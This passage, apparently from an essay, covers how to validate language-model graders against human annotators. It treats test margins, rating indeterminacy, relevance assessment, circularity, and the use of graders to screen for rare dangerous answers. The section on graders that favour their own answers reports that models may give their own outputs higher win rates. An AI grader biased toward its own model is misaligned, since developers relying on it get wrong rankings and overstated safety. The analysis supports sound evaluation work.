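With a margin of 0.15, the model wins against all three people and passes easily. With a margin of 0.10, it wins against none of them, because even Cara's p-value of 0.014 is too high after the correction for multiple tests. The model tied with Cara and did worse than the other two, so winning all three comparisons at the wider margin means only that it wasn't much worse than the people it replaced.

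Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers. Experts get the widest margin because they cost the most to replace and tend to be more reliable. But a wide margin is harder to justify when expert judgment matters because mistakes have serious consequences. The researchers accept that these consequences should also influence the choice of margin.

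The choice of margin also matters in practice. When they tried different margins on ten datasets, almost all the models passed with a margin above 0.3 and almost all failed with one below 0.05. At the suggested margins, none of the six models in the main experiment passed on a set of MT-Bench comparisons, although Zheng and colleagues had found GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench to be as high as people's. This doesn't show that the models were worse than the experts, because each expert judged only about 82 items on average and a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

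The test has a weakness when one label is much more common than the rest. In one dataset, annotators rated summaries for consistency from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, for the same reason that a program marking nothing responsive had the best agreement in the Verizon study. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

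They also warn that researchers could choose weak annotators to make the model look good. One version of their test compares the model with non-experts and uses a single expert as the grader, much as Redgrave did with its first-level reviewers. In that version, a model could pass because the non-experts were bad at the task.

### What passing the test shows

A later version of the test can use datasets in which different people labelled different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check how much the agreement within the group falls. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. Agreement here is a chance-corrected score similar to kappa, and by default the margin is 10% of the distance between the human score and perfect agreement:

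Margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The test gives a model more leeway on tasks that people do inconsistently. Replacing one person may lower agreement by at most 0.01 if human agreement is 0.9, but the allowed drop is 0.08 if human agreement is only 0.2. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below about 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

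In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model used its best prompting method, the number of passes rose to 95, or 47%. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a developer with one prompt, since trying several prompts gives a weak grader more chances to pass. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset.

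One dataset of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed the test were accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate models when a task has clear answers and people usually get them right (94% of the time here). It is weaker evidence about tasks such as judging a legal memo. Omar and colleagues also point out that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

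A pass can also hide disagreement with a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with their best prompts when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators. A developer who used one of these three as a safety grader might overlook conversations that many Latinx users would find unsafe.

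### When more than one rating is defensible

These comparisons usually require annotators to choose a single label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with asking annotators to select every label they consider reasonable. If a chatbot's joke could reasonably count as either offensive or harmless, an annotator can select both. A forced choice records only one label and omits that the annotator would also have accepted the other.

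This loss can make a worse grader look better. Suppose people rate 100 answers, of which 60 have only one defensible rating and 40 have two. Grader P gets all 60 clear answers right, but on the debatable ones it matches the rating people happened to choose only 10 times. Grader Q gets 15 clear answers wrong, but its ratings follow people's habits on the debatable ones and match theirs 35 times.

| | Clear answers matched | Debatable answers matched | Agreement with forced labels | Defensible ratings |
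|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader P | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 70% | 100% |
| Grader Q | 45 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 80% | 85% |

A developer who used forced labels would choose Grader Q, although it makes 15 indefensible judgments and Grader P makes none. If people agreed with each other 75% of the time, Grader Q would also seem better than human and Grader P worse.

Allowing several labels has two drawbacks. Annotators who accept too many labels make almost any grader look good, and some decisions need a single answer, since a producing party must either hand over a document or keep it. The developer could at least report results for the clear and debatable items separately. In the example, that would be enough to show that Grader Q has a problem.

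### Graders that favour their own answers

An AI grader may favour answers that resemble its own. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some of their competitors, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

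Overall agreement is a poor way to detect such a bias. Six chatbots make 15 possible pairs, and any one chatbot is in only five of them. If a grader wrongly chose its own answer in 10% of those comparisons, it would change only about 3% of all the verdicts:

5/15 × 0.10 = 0.033

A grader that was otherwise slightly more consistent than people could still match human agreement despite this loss. But its mistakes would all help the same chatbot, while mistakes by different people might largely cancel out. Using a grader from another company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though models from different companies tend to make some of the same errors.

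### Language models as relevance assessors

Researchers who study search engines have argued about this since at least 2023. To compare search systems, they need people to judge which documents are relevant to each query, as the assessors did in the Legal Track. This is essentially the task that first-level reviewers perform, and some researchers now want language models to do it.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) lists reasons for and against using language models to judge relevance. The main concern is that language models are not people, so researchers would need to check whether the models' judgments differ systematically from those of real users. Two 2024 papers state their positions in their titles: Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* and *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*.

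The two sides overlap, however. The references in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) also list Soboroff as a co-author of a large study of UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. He and Voorhees, whose measurements of human disagreement lawyers often cite, also worked on a paper about when assessors should ask language models for help. The dispute therefore seems to be more about whether models' judgments should become the reference standard than about whether models can help people.

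If a human grader's judgments are the standard, no system can appear better than the grader. Suppose 100 documents in a collection are relevant, and the grader finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 20 others as relevant. A search system that copied the grader would score 100% on recall and precision. A perfect system would score only 80% on both, because its 20 additional finds would count as mistakes and its 20 correct rejections as misses.

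Human reference standards also limit measured performance, but a search system can easily contain the language model that grades it, which isn't possible with a human assessor. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* calls this concern "circularity". It suggests two possible answers, that the grading model might be too expensive to use for searching or that it might have information the search system lacks.

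The answer about cost no longer works well for document review, where the expensive model already does the search, as in the Redgrave study. The answer about information could still hold if the grader had, for example, the lawyers' notes on the case or the emails before and after each message.

If a producing party used one language model to review documents and another to check the discards, shared errors could make the review look much better than it was. In the earlier example, software found 6,200 of 10,000 responsive documents and missed 3,800, a recall of 62%. Suppose the checking model also failed to recognise two-thirds of those 3,800. Even with a very large sample, the party would estimate that the software had missed only about 1,270 documents:

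Apparent recall = 6,200 / (6,200 + 1,270) = 83%

The two models might agree with each other more often than two lawyers would, which could make the estimate seem more reliable. The party could find out whether it is with the kind of blind re-review that Grossman and Cormack propose. Having a lawyer review only the documents on which the models disagreed would be cheaper, but it would miss every error the models shared.

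### Where parity with annotators is enough

A grader that is no better than people, or even slightly worse, can be good enough for ranking systems by their average quality. Suppose chatbot A really gives the better answer 60% of the time and chatbot B 40%. A person picks the better answer 71% of the time and a model 66%, and neither favours A or B. (These are the agreement figures from GDPval, used here as if they measured accuracy.) The share of comparisons that A would appear to win is:

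Person: 0.60 × 0.71 + 0.40 × 0.29 = 54.2%

Model: 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 53.2%

Both graders make the gap between A and B look smaller than it is, but both still put A ahead on average. With 1,000 comparisons, the person would rank the chatbots correctly more than 99% of the time and the model about 98% of the time. The developer could make up the difference by giving the model about 1.7 times as many comparisons, which would be cheap compared with paying a professional to spend an hour on each comparison.

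This works only if the grader's mistakes don't favour either chatbot. If B were the grader's own model, and the grader gave B 10% of the verdicts that should have gone to A, A's apparent share would fall to about 48% and B would seem better. More comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Parity is also less reassuring when a developer uses the grader to select answers. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had a model produce four attempts at a task and used GPT-5 to choose among them. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are bad but always get the highest score. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of four independent answers, about 8% of the answers it keeps will be bad:

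1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

A test on ordinary answers would find an error rate of 2%, which might be no worse than a person's.

Parity is least useful for showing that a rare, dangerous behaviour is absent. Suppose a developer wants to show that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. If a perfect grader found no such answer among 30,000, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000. If the grader caught only a random 80% of dangerous answers, the developer would need about 37,500 answers for the same confidence.

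That is a manageable increase, but the calculation assumes that the developer knows the 80% figure and that it applies to every kind of dangerous answer. A comparison with annotators on 100 ordinary answers can't provide that figure. If one in 10,000 answers is dangerous, the 100 have only a 1% chance of including one. The grader could agree with the annotators on all 100 and still be unable to recognise instructions for making a poison.

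The developer would have to collect answers known to be dangerous and count how many the grader catches. If it caught all of 59 independent examples, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of answers like those. This would be weak evidence about how well it catches other types of answers, such as instructions in another language or hidden in a story. If the grader missed one of those types completely, testing it on more ordinary answers would not reveal the problem.

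Human graders might miss the same answers as the model, which would make the model no worse than they are. But if a million answers included 100 dangerous ones, and the model and the human graders each caught 80% of them, 20 would get through whichever did the grading. To decide whether that was acceptable, the developer would need a fixed limit based on the harm those 20 answers could do, just as the IDx-DR trial had fixed targets for sensitivity and specificity.
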